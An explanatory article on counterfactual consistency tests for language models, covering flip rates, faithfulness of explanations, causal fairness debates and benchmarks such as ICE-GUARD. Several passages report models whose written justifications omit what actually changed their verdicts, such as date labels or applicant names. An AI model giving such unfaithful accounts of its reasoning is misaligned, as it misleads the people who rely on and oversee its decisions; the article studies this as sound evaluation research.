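# Counterfactual consistency tests: what changed verdicts reveal about how an AI model decides

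## What is a counterfactual consistency test?

A counterfactual consistency test checks whether an AI model's decision on a case depends on something that should not matter. The tester gives the model the case twice, changing one irrelevant detail the second time, and compares the two decisions. Researchers run these tests on language models that screen job applicants, assess patients, review computer code or grade the work of other models.

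A tester asks a language model to approve or deny a loan. The file contains the applicant's income, debts, repayment history and name, James Smith, and the model approves the loan. The tester then changes only the name, to Jamal Washington, and submits the file again. If the model now denies the loan, the income and debts cannot explain the change, because they are the same in both files. The cause is either the name or chance, since many models sometimes give different answers to the same input. This pair of names comes from *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tested eleven language models in ten fields, including lending.

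The two versions of the file form a case pair. The edit is the perturbation, the model's discrete decision is the verdict, and a flip is a difference between the two verdicts in a pair. One flip on one file proves little, so testers run many pairs and report the share that flip:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is the original version of case $i$, $x_i'$ is the perturbed version, and $f$ gives the model's verdict. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. The formula assumes that the perturbation is irrelevant to the case, which people sometimes dispute.

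Many attributes have more than two values. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff and averaged over every pair of values. With six names on one loan file, there are 15 pairs. If the model approves five versions and denies one, 5 of the 15 pairs disagree. A stricter count would mark the whole file as inconsistent, and this count tends to rise as the tester adds names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, treats the pairwise count as the primary one. Both counts miss changes that leave the verdict the same, such as a fall in the model's confidence in an approval from 90 to 55. For that reason, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also report the average absolute change in the model's scores.

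### Flips and their direction

Suppose a tester runs 200 loan files through a model, each under two names, and gets these counts:

| | Approved under the new name | Denied under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under the original name | 130 | 9 |
| Denied under the original name | 3 | 58 |

The model's verdict flipped on 12 of the 200 files, a flip rate of 6%. Nine flips went toward denial and three toward approval. The net directional difference is therefore (9 − 3)/200, or 3%, which equals the gap between the approval rates under the original names (139/200) and the new ones (133/200). If six flips had gone each way, the flip rate would still be 6%, but the net difference would be zero.

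A flip rate therefore discards direction, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors*, their paper on clinical AI agents. To recover it, they recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flipped and calculates how likely a split at least as lopsided would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way. For 9 flips against 3, the probability is about 15%, so the split is not very surprising. The same proportions in 2,000 files, 90 flips against 30, would almost never arise by chance.

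Published figures sometimes confuse flip rates with net differences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to pick the better of two answers, one labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025. They define their "verdict shift rate" as the share of judgments that change when the labels are swapped, which is a flip rate. But the values they tabulate for the date labels are net differences in how often the model chose the first answer. Their figure of 30% for OpenAI's GPT-4o (a model from 2024) is therefore a minimum for the share of verdicts that changed, because flips in opposite directions cancel.

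### Three claims a tester might make

A tester might conclude from the 12 flips in the loan example that the model is unstable, that it is biased against one set of names, or that the reasons it gives for its verdicts are false. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Instability is the easiest conclusion to support. In 12 files, the model gave two different answers to the same financial facts, which is a defect whatever the cause. The flips alone do not show that changing the names caused them, because a second run on the unchanged files might have produced as many.

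Detecting bias in one direction requires counting flips toward denial and flips toward approval separately. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in an audit of hiring software. It tests whether a demographic detail changes a candidate's ranking at all and, separately, whether the change disadvantages a particular group. A model's verdicts can flip often without favouring any group, or rarely but always against the same people. If all 12 flips had gone toward denial, the flip rate would still be 6%, but chance would be a very poor explanation for their direction.

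A claim about the model's reasons requires reading the reasons it gives. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a hiring model recommends James Smith for an interview and cites his "strong technical background". Jamal Washington's résumé shows the same background, but the model does not recommend him. The stated reason sounds sensible but omits whatever separated the two candidates. Marioriyad and colleagues measured this kind of omission by counting how often a model's written justification mentioned the label. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points with the date labels, and its justifications never mentioned them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the dates in 57% of its justifications. Counting flips alone would not have revealed this difference in disclosure, because the two models' shifts were nearly equal.

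### What "unfaithful" means

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The usual reference is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. For example, a judge who reads a sensible account of why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend will rely on that account, even if the rating came from something else. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process it describes, so a critic who keeps looking can always find some input on which it fails.

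Nobody can tell whether a language model's explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would already need to know how the model reached its verdict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Suppose the loan model denies Jamal Washington and explains that his debts are too high for his income. An observer who believes this will predict another denial for the same file with the name James Smith. If the model approves that file, the explanation has led the observer to a wrong prediction.

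This makes a paired test indirect evidence about explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 objection that many supposed measures of faithfulness only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. More than one internal process could produce the same consistent outputs.

A verdict is also called unfaithful, in a looser sense, when it departs from the criteria the model was told to apply. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for AI judges, which are language models that grade text against a written rubric. The researchers reversed the grading scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the rubric should give a different number that stands for the same grade. They then compared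 agreement between the two scales with agreement between two runs on the ordinary scale. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was lower between the scales than between the runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, grading summaries, it fell modestly, from 86.2% to 81.9%. For the older GPT-4o mini, it fell from 90.1% to 65.2%.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) studies the same departure with a regression that predicts a judge's overall verdict from the scores the same judge gave on each criterion. If the judge follows its rubric, the criterion scores should account for most of the variation in the verdicts. The share they accounted for ranged from 74% for GPT-4o mini to 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The unexplained variation may not all be hidden bias, since randomness in the verdicts would also lower the share.

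The two senses are independent. A loan model instructed to consider only income, debts and repayment history might deny an application because of the applicant's name and say so. Its explanation would be faithful even though its verdict violated the criteria. Another model might follow the criteria by denying an application because of low income, but give a false explanation by citing the applicant's debts. A test that changes only the name would detect the first model's violation but miss the second model's false explanation.

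### Where the test comes from

Paired tests were first used to study human decisions. In 1970, British researchers published a study based on matched job applications. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning distinctively White or African-American names. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names.

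The two economists also counted results by employer, which gives a measure similar to a flip rate. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White names, 3.5% favoured the African-American names, and 88% treated the two equally. In the loan example's terms, this is unequal treatment in about 12% of cases and a net difference of about 5 percentage points. Most of the employers who treated the names equally called nobody.

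The résumés each employer received were similar in quality but not identical, so one employer's unequal treatment might reflect a real difference between two résumés. Only randomly assigning names across thousands of résumés isolates the effect of the name. Testing a language model is easier because the model can receive the identical file twice, in separate sessions, with no memory of having seen it.

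Software engineers arrived at a similar design while working on a different problem. Often nobody knows what a program's output should be, so nobody can check it directly. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking the relation between two outputs instead. For example, a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way links gives answers that are hard to verify. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so if the program gives two different distances, it has a bug. Similarly, a tester may not know whether an applicant deserves a loan but can still require the same answer under both names. Agreement proves little about correctness, since both answers can be wrong.

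Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this idea to language models with a toolkit named CheckList. Its "invariance tests" apply an edit that should leave the output unchanged and count the failures. Replacing one place name with another in messages to airlines changed the answer of Google's commercial tool for classifying text as positive or negative in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%. CheckList also includes tests in which the output should respond to the edit in a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a complaint, for example, should not make its rating more positive. Invariance tests are not enough on their own, because a model that denies every loan has a flip rate of zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, require AI judges to pass both kinds of test. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit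 preserves the quality it is supposed to measure, and changes its verdict when a small edit alters that quality.

### Changing the text and changing the world

The word "counterfactual" owes much of its currency in this field to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same in a world where that person had belonged to a different demographic group. To put this formally, let $e$ be everything on record about the person, including the actual value $a$ of the protected attribute, such as race. Let $D_a$ be the decision the person gets with that value, and $D_{a'}$ the decision the same person would get with another value $a'$. The decision rule is counterfactually fair if

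$$\Pr[D_{a}=d \mid e] = \Pr[D_{a'}=d \mid e]$$

for every possible decision $d$ and every alternative value $a'$. To evaluate the right-hand side, one infers the person's unobserved background factors from the record, sets the attribute to its other value, and recomputes everything that the attribute influences. The last step needs a causal model of the world: a set of equations for how race affects, say, where a person lives and what the person earns.

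A text swap changes only the name. It leaves the address, school and income as they were, even if any of these would have been different had the applicant grown up as a member of another group. Yashwant and colleagues write that Kusner's definition maps almost directly onto paired résumés. Bellibatlu and colleagues are more careful, saying that swapping a descriptor tests invariance to the string and not a causal counterfactual.

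An example from Kusner and colleagues supports the cautious reading. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it overcharges that group. This formula would pass a text-swap test because it never uses race, but it is not counterfactually fair. In a simple linear version of the example, a formula that uses both race and colour is counterfactually fair, because the race term cancels the part of the preference for red cars that has nothing to do with aggressive driving. This formula would fail a text-swap test, because changing the race on file while leaving the car red changes the price.

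### When a flip is the goal

Researchers who study counterfactual explanations use the same count with the opposite aim. They look for a small edit that does change the model's output, to show what the output depends on. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports a "label flipping rate" with the same formula as the flip rate above, except that higher is better. Its best results on film reviews reach 100%, so every edited review changed the classifier's label.

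A related test removes the reason a model gave for its verdict. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies it to language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the experimenters edited the medical record so that the stated obstacles no longer held, and used another language model to discard edits that made the record contradictory. If the stated obstacles had driven the rejection, removing them should have changed the verdict. The best ordinary language-model system changed its verdict in 65% of the valid cases and still rejected the patient in the other 35%.

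## Who decides that a change is irrelevant?

How to interpret a flip rate depends on whether the edited feature should affect the verdict, which the tester decides before running the model. A flip rate of 6% is poor if the tester changed only the applicant's name, but it may be worryingly low if the tester doubled the applicant's debts, even though the rate is calculated the same way in both cases.

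Judging whether a change is irrelevant is often harder than it looks. Suppose a model is given the same financial analysis twice, once under the name of a large bank and once under the name of an anonymous forum user, and rates the bank's version as more reliable. The name is some evidence of quality, because the bank's analysts probably checked every figure, which a reader cannot do. In medicine, a patient's sex is irrelevant to the treatment of a cut finger but essential when the patient has sudden pain low in the abdomen, since one possible cause is a pregnancy outside the womb. A tester who swaps "man" for "woman" throughout a set that includes both kinds of case will count some correct changes of verdict as failures.

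### Four grounds for the judgment

Many testers rely on a legal or professional rule to decide which changes are irrelevant. US law, for example, forbids employers to make certain decisions because of sex. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that the way to detect such a decision is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), an instruction that would also suit a paired test.

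Testers who follow a rule don't have to defend a moral view of their own, but rules have exceptions. JudiFair, a test of AI judgments in court cases, leaves out labels that the law makes relevant. A rule may also leave unclear which edit to make. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. Changing only his sex gives a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept. Changing his spouse's sex as well gives a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would still have fired. The Supreme Court used the first comparison. Weinberger (2023), who discusses the case in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, concludes that no value-free fact about the employee settles which comparison is right.

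Where no rule applies, testers can ask experts. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response must contain, using a policy they had developed with domain experts. In medicine, testers can keep only the cases in which physicians' own answers stay the same after the edit. This makes the test cleaner but drops the contested cases, where a model's behaviour may matter most. Experts can also be wrong even when they agree. For example, UTICalc, a tool that estimates a small child's risk of a urinary tract infection, used race as a predictor, and researchers later found significant racial bias in the tool.

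The case for calling a change irrelevant is strongest when the two versions are formally equivalent. An income of $3,000 a month is $36,000 a year, so a loan model should give the same verdict for either wording. Similarly, renaming a variable throughout a computer program doesn't change what the program does. But relevance also depends on the task, since the new name has no bearing on whether the program is secure but does affect how easy it is to read. Formal equivalence can't settle whether race, age or the prestige of a university is relevant.

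Otherwise, the tester decides which changes are irrelevant, often without stating the assumption. DiscrimEval, a widely used set of yes-or-no decisions about people, covers loans, jobs and dating. As Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, it assumes that one should be equally willing to date people who differ only in age, gender and race. Few people who accept that principle for loans follow it in dating. The same flip rate can therefore reflect a serious fault in a loan scenario and an ordinary preference in a dating scenario.

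### A name carries more than race

Even if everyone agrees that race should not affect a loan decision, the tester still has to change race and nothing else. Replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington" also changes what the file implies about the applicant's age and social class, and the two names appeared with different frequency in the model's training text. *Compared to What* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes other things along with the variable of interest.

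Their argument rests on an assumption that statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. Let $Y(a,k)$ be the model's output, say its probability of approving the loan, when the file expresses the attribute value $a$ through the wording $k$. The assumption is that

$$Y(a,k)=Y(a,k')$$

for every value $a$ and any two wordings $k$ and $k'$ that express it. Suppose instead that a model approves a file 70% of the time under the name Greg, 64% under Brad, 60% under Jamal and 66% under Darnell. Swapping Greg for Jamal lowers the approval rate by 10 points, while swapping Brad for Darnell raises it by 2. "The effect of race" then has no single value. A tester can report an average, but the average depends on the list of names.

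Models do respond to these other properties of names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. The name's gender had the largest influence, followed by its age, its popularity and, last, its race. If the same order held in lending decisions, carelessly chosen names could produce a "race effect" that came mostly from age or rarity. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) linked models' treatment of a name to its demographics and to how many pieces the software splits it into.

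Class is especially hard to separate from race. *AgentFairBench* asked several models what each name in its test suggested. One model read 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, and another read none of them that way. For a panel of people, the figure was 56%. No model read any White-coded name as lower in status.

An association of this kind does not prove that class drives the verdict. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring that surname in a later decision. Evidence about human decision-makers is divided. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* analysed an audit of legislators and found no sign that they responded to what the names suggested about wealth or political resources, but other research has linked legislators' replies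 to the class a name implies.

For language models, the choice of cue matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

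Testers can respond by narrowing the question to one exact edit, repeating the test with many wordings to see whether the result holds, or estimating an average over wordings. Yang and colleagues take the last approach and compare the swap with harmless paraphrases that alter about as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. If the swap causes more change than the paraphrases do, it has an effect beyond general sensitivity to wording. But as they acknowledge, the result is still an average over the particular wordings used, not the effect of race or gender itself.

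### Is race the kind of thing a tester can swap?

Better lists of names might reduce these problems, but Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that no list could remove them. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears make-up to pass as a white man, and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free.

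The usual account of such a test treats race like a drug in a clinical trial. The experimenter gives it to one of two otherwise identical people and compares the outcomes. This assumes that race can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Like many scholars, Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a social construction. In this view, slavery, segregation and immigration law created the categories, and a name or a skin colour is only a sign of them.

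The same history affects how people read everything else on a résumé. Suppose a researcher lists a high-school diploma for both a Black and a white applicant. An employer who knows that many cities neglected the schools in Black neighbourhoods may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could instead give both applicants a mostly white school, an integrated school or a test score, but each of these also has racial associations. So even when the résumés match, the employer does not see two applicants who differ only in race.

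Stripping the associations away wouldn't help either. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, that would leave only the bare signs, and disliking those would be like disliking freckles: irrational, but not a wrong that needs its own body of law. She thinks paired tests can still provide evidence of discrimination. They convince people because people already agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment. Without that agreement, a matched pair settles little. Suppose a man and a woman apply for a job with identical résumés and in identical skirts, and only the woman gets an offer. Whether the man suffered discrimination depends on what one thinks workplaces should expect men and women to wear.

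Weinberger replies that a test can reveal unequal treatment without explaining what race is. He borrows an example from Kohler-Hausmann, a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Dressing a commoner in a cape and watching the other pedestrians would be a good way to find out whether they treat the two groups differently, though it would not show why Royals have their rank or whether the custom is wrong. On this view, a tester who edits an applicant's name changes a signal of race, while the applicant's race stays the same. The signal becomes what it would probably have been if the applicant were of another race.

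Weinberger admits that the method works only when the signals are few and separable. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with the candidates' genders reversed, and many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original. But people react differently to a smiling man than to a smiling woman, so a fair reversal might have to change the smiles too, and then other gestures, and it is not obvious where to stop. He also concedes that his approach cannot separate race from class.

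A short loan file is an easy case by this standard because a tester can read every line, but longer texts are harder. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* cites a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after the identifying details were removed. A new name on such a résumé may contradict the rest of the text.

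Mossé and colleagues offer a different reply. They compare race to the colour red. When a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and, at a less detailed level, that it pecked because the object was red. They treat race, like red, as a high-level summary of many lower-level features, and researchers must list which combinations of features count as which race. The summary is exact only if every low-level way of making the same high-level change has the same effect. This closely resembles the condition that names fail. A looser version requires only that the effects be similar. Researchers with different lists can still reach different verdicts about discrimination, but they can see where they disagree.

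In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say outright that tests of discrimination are possible. They ask researchers to state their views on what race consists of and what treatment is fair. Suppose a prosecutor sees that a suspect is Black and therefore assumes the suspect has a criminal record. A study that holds the perceived record constant removes part of the effect of race. There may be good reasons to do this, but they are moral reasons, and researchers often present the choice as purely statistical.

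The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. If changing an applicant's name turns an approval into a denial, and chance does not explain the change, the model treats the two names unequally. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is consistent with that. To call the result racial discrimination, a tester must also argue that the name signals race and that applicants with the same finances deserve the same answer. In lending, few people would dispute the second claim.

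### Editing the consequences as well

Under Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness, a tester who changes a person's race must also change whatever race would have influenced. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tried edits with and without these further changes on a model that makes predictions from tables. They used the UTICalc data on children and the records of 6,172 defendants from a Florida county. In one set of pairs, they changed only race. In the other, a small language model also changed any feature it classified as one that race would have affected.

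To check the language model's edits, the researchers estimated from the data which features influence which others. They discarded the edited records that didn't fit these estimates, about 32% of the medical records and 23% of the defendants' records. The check can be wrong because it assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes.

The researchers then used each set of pairs to find a direction in the model's internal activity that represents race, and pushed the model away from it. With the race-only pairs, this usually reduced the average effect of race on the predicted probabilities by 0.089 to 0.154, but in one combination it increased the effect by 0.165. With the fuller edits, the effect fell by only 0.018 to 0.088, and accuracy dropped by at most 2 percentage points. One of the race-only directions lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The sets also differed in size and filtering,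 so the type of edit may not explain the whole difference.

Even with fuller edits, the tester must still judge what is relevant. The researchers told the language model to change whatever race would plausibly affect, and also to avoid stereotypes. These instructions conflict for a defendant with four earlier offences on file. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the same man might have a shorter record had he been white, but shortening it looks very much like a stereotype. Some methods distinguish between the causal paths that lead from race to the outcome and treat only certain paths as unfair. Someone still has to decide which paths are fair, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) explains.

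### When the edited case is faulty

Language models now write many of the edited cases, often badly. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams and asked them for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Unlike the edits in a consistency test, these were supposed to change the verdict.

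One success involved the dose of a blood thinner. Raising the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25%, met the requirements. The 672 failures break down as follows:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The edit left the answer unchanged | 385 |
| The edit changed too much of the case | 175 |
| The model restated the target answer instead of changing the facts | 104 |
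| The software could not read the output | 8 |

The best model, Google's MedGemma 27B, succeeded in 63% of its attempts and the worst in 10%. Some tasks may have been impossible, since the researchers took the first alternative answer on the list as the target. Two of the six models also judged whether the edits were plausible, and no clinician checked their judgments. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900, including some on its own edits, and MedGemma made the other 63.

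The same study also included an ordinary consistency test, which placed a phrase such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" before each question. One question was about a 25-year-old woman with double vision, so the added phrase made the case contradictory. The model's answer changed, but this is little evidence of how it treats race or sex. Across all the cases, 20.3% of answers changed, and the researchers describe the test as a stress test because their template could create such contradictions. Faulty edits can also hide a problem. If the model does not associate a name with any particular group, swapping the name may change no answers, even if the model treats the groups being compared very differently.

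### When equal treatment is the mistake

All the tests so far assume that the right answer is the same for both versions, or at least that the tester can find cases where it is. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They argue that models also need "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. Under US law, for example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A shop that bans headwear may reject a job applicant for wearing a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab.

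The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer picks out one group. In the other half, the correct answer is that the groups do not differ. They scored the models with two measures:

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}\qquad\text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On the questions where a difference is correct, $A$ counts the answers that pick the right group, $B$ those that pick the wrong group and $C$ the answers of "no difference". $D$ and $E$ count the answers that pick one group or the other when neither is correct. The first measure shows how many real differences a model identifies. The second falls when the model also picks a group where no difference is warranted. A model that always answers "no difference" would have a flip rate of zero on a name swap and a DiffAware score of zero.

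Half of the sets concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. The other half concern values, such as whether an employer should make a greater effort to recruit a particular group. People disagree about these values, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept.

Ten models were tested in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to be unbiased usually made DiffAware scores worse. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to report differences where there were none.

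*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation for the low scores. When a model has to identify the relevant differences and decide what is fair in a single step, it may fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. The researchers instead asked first which differences mattered, and then for a decision. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision directly, so at least some of the earlier errors came from how the question was asked.

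## Do names and credentials change AI decisions about people?

Changing an applicant's name in a short written case rarely changes a recent model's verdict. Changing the prestige of a source changes it more often, mainly in investment advice, where the source may deserve some weight. ICE-GUARD, a benchmark by Basu and Chakraborty, is the broadest test of both, and it uses swaps such as replacing James Smith with Jamal Washington.

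### Three kinds of swap in ten fields

ICE-GUARD consists of 3,000 short invented cases in ten fields, with 100 cases per field for each of three kinds of swap. Demographic swaps change a name or a stated identity. Authority swaps change the prestige of a source or credential, for instance from MIT to "State University". Framing swaps reword the same fact to sound better or worse, for instance from "95% of patients survived the procedure" to "5% of patients died during the procedure". For each version, the model picks a decision from a fixed list and gives a brief rationale.

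In February 2026, the researchers tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, demographic swaps flipped 2.2% of verdicts, authority swaps 5.8% and framing swaps 5.0%. They concluded that research on bias has focused too narrowly on demographics. The table gives their results for five fields and the mean for all ten. The last row is recalculated from their figures, excluding finance.

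| Field | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Mean of ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Mean without finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The researchers also ran 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". The models flipped on about 5% of these. Name swaps changed verdicts less often than these trivial edits did, and the averages for authority and framing are close to the control rate. Without finance, all three averages fall below it. Across the whole experiment, the models flipped on 140 of roughly 3,260 pairs, fewer than the 163 or so expected at a 5% rate. The control rate is rough, since it is based on only about 15 flips.

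Each model also saw only ten of the 100 vignettes for each combination of field and swap. Each figure in the table pools eleven models, so it is based on about 110 pairs. The 22.6% for authority in finance represents about 24 flips and has a 95% confidence interval of 15.7% to 31.5%. Only three of the 30 combinations have intervals entirely above 5%: authority in finance, framing in finance and authority in hiring.

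These samples are too small to show much about the effect of names. No lending verdict flipped, but the interval extends to 3.4%, which just includes the 3.2-point gap in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. In hiring, about three verdicts flipped, which could result from a gap of that size or from a little randomness alone. The flip rates also count changes in either direction, so they don't show which names did better.

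Comparisons between individual models are weaker still. Overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5 to 7.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on at most 300 pairs each. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a flip rate of 2% for demographic swaps and 1% for each of the other kinds, contrary to the paper's claim that no model was most sensitive to demographic swaps. That difference is a single flip, since there were only about 100 pairs per kind of swap.

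Basu and Chakraborty propose a further check against chance. For each vignette, they make 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the real swap flips the verdict on vignette $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{c}_i$ be the share of the random substitutions that flip it. The "win rate" is the share of vignettes on which the real swap does more than the random ones:

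$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{d_i>\bar{c}_i\}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i=\text{flip rate}$$

The check confirms a systematic effect only if the win rate is above 55%. A swap can win only on a vignette where it flips the verdict, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate. The highest flip rate for any field was 22.6%, so the check, as defined, would fail to confirm even a large, real effect of that size.

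Invented vignettes may also be easier than real cases. To test this, the researchers built 300 cases from the records of real defendants and gave them to GPT-5.2. Its verdict flipped on 7.5% of 200 demographic swaps, 14% of 50 authority swaps and 16% of 50 framing swaps. The researchers infer that the invented cases probably understate the problem. However, they compared GPT-5.2's results on the real records with the average of eleven models on the invented criminal cases, so the difference could come from the choice of model. GPT-5.2's own rates on invented cases from all ten fields were only 2%, 6% and 3%, which gives their inference some support.

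### When the credential is evidence

The finance result is the strongest in ICE-GUARD and the hardest to call a bias. One vignette describes a company, Silverline Analytics, with revenue of $285 million, a gross margin of 72%, annual growth of 28% and a share price of 42 times earnings. In one version, JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector calls it a strong buy with a target of $450. In the other, the same rating and target come from a retail investor's blog. A model changed its recommendation from buy in the first version to hold in the second.

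ICE-GUARD counts the changed verdict as a failure because the company's figures are the same in both versions. But the source of a financial analysis can be evidence of its quality, and the company's figures alone are weak grounds for buying a share. The changed verdict shows that the model gave weight to the source. To show that it gave too much, a tester would need to know how much more accurate such analysts are than such bloggers, and compare the size of the model's change with that difference.

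The same problem affects the 10.9% figure for authority in hiring. A degree from a highly selective university is some evidence of ability. An employer may still choose to ignore it as a matter of policy, perhaps because it also reflects family income. If the employer has told the model to judge only skills and experience, a flip violates that instruction.

Framing flips are harder to justify when the two wordings are exactly equivalent, as the survival and death rates are. If all the finance wordings were equivalent, the 20.4% there should worry people more than the 22.6%. But ICE-GUARD also counts "positive/negative descriptions" as framing, and two descriptions of a company can differ in content as well as tone.

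### What "reasoned" flips show

Basu and Chakraborty also wanted to know whether the 140 flips were real or noise, so they compared the two rationales the model had given in each pair, using a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They called a flip "spurious" if each rationale followed from the other, and "reasoned" if not. Of the 140 flips, 80% were "reasoned".

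The "reasoned" label means only that the rationales differed, which is to be expected whatever caused the flip, though it suggests that the model had thought the matter through. A model could choose between buying and holding Silverline at random and then write a sentence defending its choice. It might defend buying by writing that 28% growth justifies the price, and holding by writing that 42 times earnings leaves little room for disappointment. Neither sentence follows from the other, so the check would label the flip "reasoned". It would give the same label if the blog had caused the flip and neither rationale mentioned it.

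So the check can't distinguish between noise, reliance on the credential, and a real weighing of the evidence. Removing the stated reason, as the experimenters did in the clinical-trial test, would be more informative.

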